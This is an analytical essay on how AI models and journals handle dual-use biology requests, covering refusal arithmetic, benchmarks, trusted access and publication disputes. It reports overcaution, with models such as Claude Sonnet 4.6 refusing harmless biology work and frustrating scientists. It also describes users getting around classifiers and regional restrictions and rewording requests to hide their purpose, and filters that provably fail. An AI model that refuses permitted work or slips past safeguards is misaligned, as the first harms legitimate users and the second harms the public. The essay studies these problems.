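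Training a model to restate requests in plain words is the most promising approach to harmful requests rewritten as mathematics. The other training methods require the model to register the harm in some way, whereas restating uses its general ability to interpret text, which usually extends to more kinds of input than its refusals do. As models get better at working with unfamiliar forms, they should also get better at recognising what requests in those forms mean. This advantage disappears if a model solves an equation without considering what the equation describes, which it can easily do.

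A developer could train for this by having the model say what a formal problem appears to describe before solving it. The training examples would need to include many harmless problems in the same notation, or the model might learn to refuse mathematics. For most of these harmless problems, the model should say that the problem could describe many things, and then solve it.

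## Requests that no longer show their purpose

Restating a formal problem in plain words helps only if the problem still shows what it is about. Suppose a cook who is boiling an egg asks how the centre of a solid body warms up in a hotter fluid. Nothing in the question refers to an egg, so a model can't discover that the question is about one by restating it, however accurately. With a request like this, the model can only estimate how likely it is that someone who writes it means harm.

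### How much wording can reveal

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change such an estimate:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds, before anyone reads the request, that the asker means harm. The likelihood ratio is the chance that a harmful asker would use this wording, divided by the chance that a harmless asker would.

Suppose 1 request in 100,000 comes from someone who means harm. Nobody knows the real figure, so this one is only an illustration. The prior odds are then 1 to 99,999. If people who mean harm are 10,000 times as likely as others to use a certain wording, the posterior odds are 10,000 to 99,999, so the probability that a request with that wording is from someone who means harm is about 9%. If they are only twice as likely to use it, the probability is about 1 in 50,000.

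A million requests would include 10 harmful ones. If half of the harmful askers use a particular wording, a filter that blocks it stops 5 harmful requests and misses the other 5. If harmful askers are 10,000 times as likely as harmless ones to use that wording, the filter also blocks about 50 harmless requests. If they are only twice as likely, a quarter of harmless askers use it, and the filter blocks about 250,000 harmless requests.

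No training on the request alone can improve these figures. A filter that sees only the text must treat identical requests alike, whoever sent them. More generally, if no wording is more than k times likelier from a harmful asker, then every possible filter obeys

share of harmful requests refused ≤ k × share of harmless requests refused

because each wording it refuses adds at most k times as much to the left side as to the right. With k = 2, a filter that catches 90% of harmful requests has to refuse at least 45% of harmless ones. With k = 1, it refuses both kinds at the same rate, and d′, the measure of how well refusals separate them, is zero. Removing detail from a request pushes the ratio towards 1.

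A low probability of harm doesn't settle whether to answer. Refusing makes sense when

p × L > (1 − p) × B

where p is the probability that the asker means harm, L is the loss from helping someone who does, and B is the loss from refusing someone who doesn't. If L is 1,000 times B, the break-even point is about 1 in 1,000, so a model should refuse at 9% and answer at 1 in 50,000. If L is a million times B, it should refuse in both cases. It should even refuse at the starting rate of 1 in 100,000, when the wording has revealed nothing at all. A developer can therefore have good reason to block a whole subject while believing that almost everyone who asks about it is harmless. But L counts only the harm that the answer adds, so it is small when the answer is vague or easy to find elsewhere.

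### Five cases from biology

Biology requests often carry a risk of great harm while revealing little about their purpose, since much biological knowledge is dual-use. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists got around the company's regional restrictions and used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic withholds their names, institutions and countries, and does not claim that they intended harm.

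Two of the cases involved research that could make viruses more dangerous. In one, a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application, although Claude later gave editorial help with write-ups of the research. In the other, classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited a researcher to the company's weakest ones. Over several weeks and thousands of messages, those models gave help that Anthropic judged minor and mostly clerical.

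The classifiers let through most of the work in the other three cases. In one, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for dual-use virus research in about an hour. The other two used Claude to design or redesign toxins, largely with medical aims. Anthropic says the classifier let the toxin work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from information about known weapons with catastrophic potential, and these were new compounds that might become medicines. Some users worded their descriptions to reveal less about their work.

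These cases stood out largely because of information about the users. The content of the blocked grant application worried Anthropic more because the work was to take place at a military research institute. In the toxin cases, the company banned the accounts for breaking its regional rules, which it could do without deciding what the toxins were for.

Sometimes the person making a request doesn't know its purpose. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If a model had asked one of them what an experiment was for, an honest answer would have been misleading.

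Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot "simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" in highly technical dual-use fields, because nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in them. It argues that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is trusted access, which limits them to users whose identity and purpose have been checked.

The claim about classifiers is correct for requests that harmful and harmless askers are about equally likely to write. It is too strong for biology in general, where many requests do show their purpose. Five selected cases also don't support the phrase "the only safe way", because they show what got past classifiers but not how well trusted access would have worked.

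Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion. It sells access to the models, and Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reports that it is also developing drugs. If Anthropic decides which scientists may use its strongest models, it may be deciding what its competitors can use. The probability argument holds regardless of who makes it, but the case descriptions rest on records that only Anthropic can see. However, the company gains little by admitting that its model drafted a worrying grant application in an hour.

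Outside responses to the report have been mixed. In *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, welcomed its transparency and warned against dismissing its findings or overreacting to them. He also wrote that there is now clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. The report as a whole, which also covers hacking and fraud, supports that claim, but the biology cases are weaker evidence because they don't establish what the scientists intended. Readers could easily take the CBS News headline, "Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development", as a claim about the scientists' purpose.

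Other critics want someone besides the developer to judge the danger. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, that the public needs to know that the most powerful models are being reviewed for national security risks. An online critique, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, objects that Anthropic's assessment of that model's chemical and biological risks relies largely on subjective evidence. Anthropic let outside reviewers test a version of the model for some other risks but has disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological ones. This gap is serious because L determines how much blocking is justified, and the company that does the blocking currently also estimates L.

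### The cost of blocking widely

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. When a classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the model's general release by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some users' sessions stopped partway through a task.

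In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, while requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests. If so, few of the original blocks happened because the text lacked evidence of the request's purpose. A patient's question about a cholesterol result reads differently from a virologist's question about an experiment, but the first classifier was too broad to separate them. The remaining blocks are harder to remove because they include dual-use work, where the text may not be enough to show the purpose.

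An outside test gives a broader picture. For BioTIER, a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, 15 experts wrote 542 prompts in three tiers of risk:

| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | No general user; a few specially vetted biosecurity testers |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

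Every prompt in the middle tier has two right responses, depending on who is asking. The benchmark scores refusal as correct because it tests models as a member of the public would use them.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on the prompts, ten times each. Refusal rates for the upper two tiers ranged from 5.6% to 96.4% across models. Most models answered more than 98% of the lowest tier, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused more of the hazardous prompts than any other model, answered only 76.3%. Its false refusals were mostly on borderline topics. Anthropic's models were also more likely than other developers' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. Removing detail tends to turn a practical question into a conceptual one, so this caution may stop some disguised requests, but it also affects students and curious readers.

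The scores are limited because the harmless prompts tend to be shorter and more conceptual than the hazardous ones, so a model could partly tell them apart by style. *RefusalBench* reduces this problem with 47 sets of three prompts that share the same framing and differ only in risk. BioTIER also records whether an answer contained what the user asked for, but not whether it was accurate or useful. One developer's strictness provides limited protection when others are lax. The least restrictive model alone answered 379 of the study's 398 hazardous prompts, though it may have answered some badly.

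SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the 144 lowest-tier prompts on October 29 and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous prompts. The model's d′ therefore rose from about 2.0 to 2.5, which means the safeguards had become better at distinguishing the two kinds of prompt.

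xAI's Grok 4.7 changed in a different way. Its refusals of hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% over roughly a month, and it answered slightly more of the harmless ones. Its d′ stayed near 3, which suggests that its safeguards had become more lenient without becoming more accurate. These d′ values are rough, because small changes near 0% or 100% affect them a great deal. Grok separates the two sets better than Opus 5.5 on this measure, yet it answers about a fifth of the hazardous prompts, compared with 1%. Which is preferable depends on L.

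A system that refuses many requests can still miss hidden hazards. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) introduced BioSecBench-Refusal, a benchmark that includes routine research tasks and tasks that conceal a biosecurity risk. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that systems from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tended to refuse the routine tasks more often than the risky ones. This is worse than excessive caution, because refusing at random would have done better. The concealed risks left evidence in the tasks, but the systems failed to use it.

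Working scientists bear much of the burden of refusals. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes the bioengineer Patrick Boyle on using frontier AI in May 2026: "my daily experience is one of frustration". Boyle also co-authored the benchmark, so his complaint and its results are not independent of each other.

### Evidence that is too costly to find

Some requests contain evidence of their purpose that would take too much computing to extract. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for some language models, no efficient filter can tell some harmful prompts from innocent ones.

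Their main theorem needs four conditions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic problems that take a set amount of computing time to solve, with no short cut even for someone who has many computers.
- The filter runs much faster than the model. This is realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would cost about as much to run.
- Innocent prompts vary widely.
- The model is one that the researchers construct for the proof.

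Further theorems remove the limit on the filter's speed and apply to any filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for feasible computation, but they assume that the model cooperates with the malicious user. Another theorem covers filters that check answers. It again uses a constructed model, along with a standard of harm defined for the proof.

These results have very few implications for ordinary use. Ball and colleagues prove that such models exist, but not that any model on the market is one of them, and they acknowledge that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. They also don't estimate how often filters fail on requests that people actually write. A filter can still stop most harmful requests even if a perfect one is impossible. The theorems apply to filters outside the model, so they don't establish what detectors attached to its internal activity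 could do.

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the theorems rule out any guarantee that a fast external filter will work for every possible model. Ball and colleagues defend such results by noting that cryptographic weaknesses that first looked artificial have later led to real attacks.

They conclude more broadly that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, so a model has to judge requests for itself. The model's own judgment may help when a request's purpose is present but hard to find, because the model has to find it anyway to answer. It does not help when the purpose is missing from the request, as in the cook's question.

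### Knowing who is asking

Anthropic argues for using evidence from outside the request, such as signals from accounts and institutions, along with enough stored data to notice misuse.

An account's history can turn many weak signals into a strong one. When pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. If each of seventeen requests is twice as likely from a harmful asker as from a harmless one, their combined ratio is 2^17, or about 131,000. That would raise the probability of harm from 1 in 100,000 to 57%.

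In practice the requests are rarely independent. Someone developing a vaccine may ask nearly the same seventeen questions as someone developing a weapon, because the work has the same steps. Once a reviewer knows what the project is, each further question about it adds little evidence. The history of requests helps most when they fit together into something with only one plausible use, or when they conflict with what the user says about the work.

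Identity checks change the estimated rate of harmful askers before anyone reads a request. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a check accepts 95% of harmless applicants and 5% of harmful ones. Among people who pass, the rate of harmful askers falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1.9 million. If L is a million times B, a model should refuse a request from an unverified user and answer the same request from a verified one.

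The check is much worse at identifying dangerous people. Of those who fail it, only about 1 in 5,300 means harm. The others lack the right documents or employer, so failing the check is a reason to limit someone's access but hardly a reason to suspect them.

Anthropic already runs programmes of this kind. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Claude models with safeguards that permit more biology work. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company is also working with the US government on access to its Mythos-class models for life sciences research, and has enrolled the first participants.

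Verifying a user's identity doesn't reveal their purpose. The researcher whom Anthropic's classifiers restricted to its weakest models was working in what the company calls a credible institutional context, and a scientist at Biopreparat could have shown real credentials. Verification may still deter misuse, because users who have given their real name and employer have more to lose. It also gives investigators somewhere to start if something goes wrong. Both benefits are weaker when the institution itself is behind the misuse.

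The checks also reduce users' privacy, as do the records that Anthropic wants to store to detect misuse. For a laboratory, those records may include unpublished results and plans for new drugs. Anthropic observes that researchers inadvertently disclose secrets to Claude that are valuable for defence. A drug company might reasonably worry about what else researchers disclose, especially to a supplier with its own drug programme.

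*BioRefusalAudit* (2026) suggests monitoring a model's internal activity instead of transcripts of its conversations, which could reduce how much private text people read. But the internal activity depends on the request, so it can't reveal anything about the asker that the request left out.

Trusted access can also make science less open. Checks based on credentials favour people at established institutions over independent researchers, students and newcomers to a field. Checks based on nationality or affiliation exclude many scientists who are doing nothing wrong. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Banning those institutions would stop that work along with the worrying projects.

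These drawbacks are easier to justify when the restricted area is small. Marshall and colleagues propose leaving most biology open to everyone, asking for verification only for the middle tier, and keeping the highest tier closed even to most verified researchers. By the same arithmetic, closing the highest tier can make sense, because if L is ten million times B, a 1 in 1.9 million chance of harm is still too high.

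## Biosecurity disputes over publishing findings without the details

Editors of scientific journals face a similar problem to AI developers. They can't ask everyone who reads a published article what they plan to do with it. When a finding could help someone cause harm, a common proposal is to publish the general result and leave out the details. This removes detail from the answer rather than from the request. Editors, officials and scientists in biology have argued about this proposal for more than twenty years.

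### Ideas, data and attention

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and may cause harm or help someone to cause it. He distinguished data hazards, which come from specific data such as the blueprint for a weapon, from idea hazards, which come from a general idea even without a detailed specification. His example of an idea hazard is the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs because "the details can be figured out". Merely learning that something is possible can also help a developer, who then knows that the effort may succeed.

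Leaving out detail reduces a data hazard but can leave an idea hazard intact. For example, a newspaper might reveal the secret of a café's best-selling dish without printing the recipe. If the dish is deep-fried ice cream, a rival cook who reads only those words can probably work out the rest in an afternoon. If it is a stew with a blend of eleven spices, knowing that the blend exists gives the rival almost no help.

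Bostrom's term "attention hazard" covers information that is already public. An adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm, and a warning about the most potent ones can shorten the search. Clumsy secrecy can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

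*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan learned that they thought such weapons useful and began developing its own. Later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioterror programme. Both accounts are right only if historians and journalists judged motives correctly. If they did, leaving out technical detail would not have helped, because the concern itself conveyed the idea.

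Lewis and colleagues also argue that the danger depends on who might misuse the information. If the likely misusers are a few highly capable adversaries, they will probably make any easy discovery themselves, so publishing it mostly helps defenders. But publicising even an easy discovery can be risky if the likely misusers are numerous and unskilled, because many of them would never have made it.

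### The milk-supply model

In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University built a mathematical model of a terrorist attack on the US milk supply. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish their paper in late May. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the US Department of Health and Human Services, objected that the paper was a "road map for terrorists", according to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*. The Academy postponed publication and met with officials. *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) reported that the Academy published the paper about a month later with no substantive changes.

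The officials therefore only delayed publication, and the delay kept little secret. Wein had described the threat in a *New York Times* opinion piece in May, and the paper had already circulated widely as a preprint. The objection also came late. Wein had discussed the work with HHS, the White House and the dairy industry the previous autumn and had sent HHS a copy. He heard nothing back and assumed there was no problem.

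Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, defended the decision in an editorial that Reason's *Bioterrorism* quotes at length. He argued that a terrorist could already find all the useful information with a simple web search, while open publication would let other scientists criticise the model and suggest better defences, often in ways nobody could predict. He also warned that if only government contractors did such analyses, in secret, state governments and the public would be poorly informed, and the federal government might badly overestimate or underestimate the danger.

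HHS was not persuaded. Its spokesman said that if the Academy was wrong, HHS would have to deal with the consequences. In the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006), Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association objected to the claim that the paper contained nothing new for terrorists. He thought people should worry about a wider group, including copycats and mentally ill people who might get the idea from the publicity.

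Alberts and Detlefsen were partly talking about different hazards, so both could be right. Alberts's point about web searches concerns data, and it is a good answer to worries about someone who already plans an attack. Detlefsen worried about attention, which matters most for someone who has no such plan. Removing the numbers from the paper would have done little about his worry, since a newspaper had already printed the general idea. His evidence was also thin. One source he quoted concluded that copycat crime mainly affects how criminals act, not whether they want to, and that its specific link to media coverage was unknown.

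The attempt to stop publication probably drew more attention to the research. Detlefsen counted more than 500 newspapers that ran the story. Lewis and colleagues warn that arguing publicly over whether to release a finding advertises it and reveals which approaches experts fear most.

Alberts's argument about criticism soon gained some support. In meetings with officials, the Academy learned that milk processing had improved since 2001, so the country might be safer than the model suggested. Wein told Stanford's business school that the estimated toll might be too high (Stanford GSB, 2005). The security researcher Milton Leitenberg questioned other assumptions, including how easily terrorists could mount such an attack.

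According to Detlefsen, the best studies of how well processing protects milk were not public, and Wein had relied on research into other foods. If so, the secrecy of those studies contributed to his alarming estimate, which officials then tried to keep secret too. However, some of the corrections came from private conversations with government and industry, so the episode is a reason to consult them as well as to publish.

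No such attack is known to have followed, but this is weak evidence that publication was safe. As an invented example, suppose the chance of an attack over twenty years was 1% without the paper and 2% with it. Publication would have doubled the risk, but the chance of seeing no attack would have fallen only from 99% to 98%. For the same reason, the absence of an attack can't show that the paper made the milk supply safer.

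### The H5N1 papers

Alberts suggested the milk paper as a case study for a new federal panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which first met two days after the paper appeared. Six years later the board faced a harder case, involving papers submitted to *Science* and *Nature* by two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan. The teams had made the H5N1 bird flu virus more transmissible between mammals.

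The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements that followed. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The recommendation was not binding, but it was unanimous, and the board's members called it unprecedented in the life sciences. In January the researchers agreed to suspend such experiments for 60 days.

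In Bostrom's terms, the board wanted to release the idea and withhold the data. It knowingly accepted the idea hazard so that governments could prepare for the possibility that the virus might come to spread easily between mammals in nature. Scientists had not known whether it could ever do so.

According to Physics Today's *New York Times, Washington Post examine science's bird flu dilemma*, Fouchier argued for full publication because knowing that the risk was real should push countries to eliminate the virus in birds, and knowing the specific genetic changes should help scientists who monitor bird flu spot a dangerous strain. The board's plan would have preserved the first benefit, since it needs only the general conclusion, but the second needs the details.

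The board's plan therefore depended on a way to give the details to people who monitored the virus. In December the government announced that it was working on one. The journals had agreed in principle to leave out the details if the government succeeded, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. But the system wasn't ready when the board met again in March 2012. The board urged the government to create one quickly and noted that many of the obstacles were legal.

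By then the board had received revised manuscripts, new unpublished data and a classified security briefing. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

The two sides read Fouchier's paper very differently:

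| Question | Majority (12) | Minority (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Would the details enable misuse soon? | No, as the paper was then written | Yes, immediately and directly |
| Would they help public health? | They might improve monitoring and preparation | Probably not soon, because monitoring systems could not make full use of them |
| What about other countries? | Withholding details could damage cooperation on influenza | Cooperation is essential, but the benefits of the data would still be slow to arrive |

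The majority was concerned about cooperation with countries where bird flu circulates. These countries share virus samples with foreign laboratories, and under a 2011 agreement they can expect part of the benefits in return. The World Health Organization had warned in December that the research must not undermine this agreement. If the United States had kept the results from these countries, they might have become less willing to share samples.

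Both papers appeared in full after the details had been withheld for months. The majority still advised that Fouchier's paper should not include certain further information that would make misuse easier.

The board's stated reasons don't suggest that it gave up on omitting details, though the case is often described as a reversal. The manuscripts had changed, the board had new information, and it expected other findings to emerge soon that only some people should see. The dispute also didn't test whether omitting details works, because the journals never published the shortened versions. Michael Farzan, a Harvard microbiologist, thought that withholding such information was "almost certainly futile". He may have been right, since the board expected other laboratories to consider similar experiments, but full publication made it impossible to find out how long the details would otherwise have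 stayed unknown.

The vote is stronger evidence that detail is hard to judge. Eighteen advisers had the full text, could question the scientists, and had heard from security experts, yet a third disagreed with the rest about whether the paper would enable misuse. An editor with less time and no classified briefing is unlikely to do better.

### The botulinum report

In October 2013, Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported a new type of botulinum toxin, found in a sample from a sick infant. They believed existing antitoxins would not work against it. GBH's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reports that they asked to leave its genetic sequence out of their two papers, and the editors of the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed. The plan was to keep the sequence secret until someone had developed an effective antitoxin, according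 to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*.

Leaving out the details suited this case better than the other two. The danger seemed to lie mostly in the data, because learning that a new toxin exists does not tell a reader how to obtain it. The researchers also chose the restriction themselves before publication, and it had a clear end point.

Even so, Fouchier questioned why they had published at all before the antitoxin was ready. "Why rush now?" he asked Branswell, a health reporter. David Hooper, the journal's deputy editor, replied that the discovery was important enough that scientists should know about it promptly. David Relman, who had opposed full publication of the bird flu studies, told Scientific American that the California group had done the right thing, but he did not want authors and journals to make a habit of it.

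It is less clear who advised the omission. Arnon said that federal recommendations had been "clear on the potential risks" of publishing the sequence, according to Medical Xpress (2013). Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, denied that there had been any recommendation to withhold it or condition on publishing it. Both statements could be true, because officials can warn of a risk without advising a particular response. If they are, the decision to omit the sequence belonged more to the authors and the journal than early news reports suggested.

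CIDRAP reported that researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the University of Wisconsin later examined the toxin and found it less of a threat than the first reports had suggested. Its sequence was less novel than the California group had thought, and an existing antitoxin neutralised it, so the main reason for secrecy had been mistaken.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess. The California group limited access to the toxin and its sequence, so fewer teams could check the claim or work on a treatment. Paul Keim, who had chaired the federal board during the bird flu dispute, wrote in a commentary on the new findings that it is unethical to impede competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives. In the passage that Lewis and colleagues quote, Keim doesn't accuse anyone of this, but he identifies a weakness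 in letting authors control their own sensitive data, because the people best placed to find a mistake may be their rivals.

The case supports controlled sharing at least as well as complete openness. The correction came after other laboratories received the bacterium, so it required wider access but not necessarily full publication. Full publication might have produced it sooner.

The later finding also doesn't prove that the original decision was unreasonable. Publishing a sequence can't be undone, so caution makes sense while the danger is uncertain. But secrecy can prolong that uncertainty. Lewis and colleagues think that the worst plausible outcome here was a new weapon of terror, not a global catastrophe, and that this favours at least limited disclosure. They would want stronger reasons for publishing a finding that could contribute to a catastrophic epidemic.

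### Controlled access since 2025

The bird flu plan failed partly because there was no trusted way to share the details. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, was published in *Science* in October 2025 with such an arrangement. It is a study of the checks that companies use to catch dangerous orders for made-to-order DNA. The article is public, but access to its sensitive material is controlled, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation, handles requests.

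This is close to what the federal board wanted in 2012, although an independent organisation runs it instead of the US government. The arrangement also suits this subject because those most likely to need the sensitive material, DNA companies and developers of screening software, are fairly easy to identify. The details of the bird flu studies could have been useful to health agencies and laboratories in many countries, so a list of approved readers would have been longer and more contentious.

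The arrangement is too new to judge by its results. A useful record would include how many people apply, how long they wait, how many are refused and why. Leaks are harder to measure, because someone who misused the material would have reason to hide it. Controlled access also doesn't limit what readers can learn from the public article, so any idea hazard or attention hazard remains.

Some proposals would make wider use of tiered access to biological data, keeping most data open and requiring checks on users only for the most sensitive. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies the same approach to software. It sets out risk levels for tools, criteria for deciding which users are legitimate, and ways to verify them. NTI argues that managed access also allows oversight of how people use a tool, which is difficult once anyone can download it.

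The effectiveness of rules for data and rules for AI tools depends on each other. A tool trained on restricted data may give its users some of the benefit of the data without showing it to them, so restricting the data may achieve little if the tool is open. A skilled team could also train a replacement for a restricted tool if the data are public.

### Deciding who may see the rest

Controlled access means deciding whom to trust with findings instead of what to publish. The federal board wanted to share sensitive findings with people who had "a legitimate need to know". That standard is easiest to apply to people whose jobs already involve the problem. But Alberts's argument for openness implies that a list of approved readers will leave out people whose contributions nobody expects.

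Small chances add up across many readers, just as they do when someone asks a model the same thing many times. Suppose each reader independently has a 1% chance of noticing a serious error in a paper. Twenty readers then have about an 18% chance of catching it, and 300 have about a 95% chance. This is a strong argument for a wide readership, but specialists may be much better at finding mistakes. If each specialist has a 10% chance, twenty of them have about an 88% chance. These figures are invented, and specialists who share the same training may all miss the same error.

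More readers also make a leak more likely. If each approved reader has a 1% chance of leaking the material, the chance of a leak is about 18% with twenty readers and 95% with 300. A good system would therefore admit a small number of people who are unusually likely to find mistakes and unusually unlikely to leak. The authors' rivals may be the most motivated to find errors, but the authors may be least willing to give them access, which is a good reason to let someone else decide who gets it.

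National law and custom also complicate the choice. Since 1985, US policy has been to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and Germany's constitution protects freedom of research. The main formal exceptions are security classification and export control, and the Dutch government tried to apply export control to the bird flu work. Critics consider both a poor fit for biology. A journal or non-profit can act more flexibly, but it can punish a reader who breaks an agreement only as far as a contract allows, and scientists in other countries may not accept its authority.

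All three disputes began after the researchers had finished their work, when there were already results to hide and people who wanted credit for them. Lewis and colleagues and the federal board both recommend considering the risks before an experiment starts, when funders can still change the design, agree on who will see the results, or cancel the experiment. Cancelling avoids both the idea hazard and the data hazard, at least until someone else does the work, but it gives up any warning the result might have provided. The botulinum discovery began with a sick baby, so early review could not have anticipated it.

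## When leaving out detail lowers risk

When a journal cuts detail from a paper or a model gives a general answer, the omission lowers risk only to the extent that the missing detail is hard for a dangerous reader to restore. That difficulty varies by reader, so the same omission can stop one person but barely delay another.

A reader can find the missing detail, work it out, or get a person or a machine to supply it, and will presumably choose the cheapest route:

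cost of restoring = min(cost of finding, cost of working out, cost of having it supplied)

If a detail takes 200 hours to work out and two hours to find, but a software tool can supply it in five minutes, leaving it out delays the reader by only five minutes. So leaving out a detail lowers risk only if the detail is hard to find, the answer doesn't point to it, the reader lacks the skill to work it out, and no tool can supply it.

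### What a clue is worth to different readers

A combination lock has 1,000 possible codes and allows ten tries. A clue rules out nine tenths of the codes a person still considers possible. Someone who knows nothing about the code goes from 1,000 candidates to 100, and their chance of opening the lock rises from 1% to 10%. Someone who has already narrowed the code to 100 candidates is left with ten and can try them all, so their chance rises from 10% to 100%.

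A clue that rules out nine tenths of the possibilities gives anyone who receives it log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, of information. But it adds 9 percentage points to the chance of someone who starts with 100 equally likely possibilities, and 90 points to the chance of someone who starts with 10. Nobody could discover this tenfold difference in uplift by examining the clue alone, because it depends on how many possibilities each person started with.

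Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a measure of the harmful information that a model's safe-looking answers give away. It depends on what the reader already believes. If p₀ is the reader's confidence in the right answer to a forbidden question before consulting the model, and p₁ is the confidence afterwards, then

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

The logarithm measures the information gained. Multiplying by p₁ gives more weight to gains that leave the reader nearly certain. Without it, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 would count the same as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009. For the lock, p is the reader's confidence in the correct code:

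| Codes still possible | Chance of opening the lock | Information | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, then 100 | 1%, then 10% | 3.3 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 100, then 10 | 10%, then 100% | 3.3 bits | 0.33 bits |
| 10, then 1 | 100%, then 100% | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits |

Leakage differs tenfold between a reader who starts with 1,000 codes and one who starts with 100, and so does uplift. A reader who starts with ten codes can already open the lock, so the clue gives that reader no uplift, yet the leakage is the highest in the table. Leakage measures what readers believe, so it can be high even when the clue doesn't change what they can do, which is what harm depends on.

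A developer can't tell how many possibilities a user still has to rule out. An answer that barely helps most people may give a few the last piece of information they need, and those few are likely to be the ones who have worked on the problem longest.

### Finding the detail

Leaving out a detail that appears on the first page of search results inconveniences harmless and harmful users about equally. A cook who gets only a general explanation of how heat moves through a solid can look up the boiling time in any cookbook.

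A public detail can still take a lot of work to find. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a website can't help someone who gets stuck halfway through a procedure. A reader who finds five versions of an instruction has to work out which one to trust. The defence that information is already on the internet therefore works well for publishing a single fact but less well for explaining a long procedure.

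A general answer can also make the missing details easier to find by telling the reader where to look. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from OpenAI in which GPT-5 declines to give figures in reply to a pyrotechnics question but mentions that the manufacturer's data sheet contains them. The answer also tells the user to work under a licensed professional. Sending someone to a manufacturer is much safer than sending them to an open web page, because a manufacturer can ask who wants the data and why.

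### Working it out

The strongest argument that general answers are safe is that even complete written instructions won't be enough for a project that depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain from practice and find hard to put into words.

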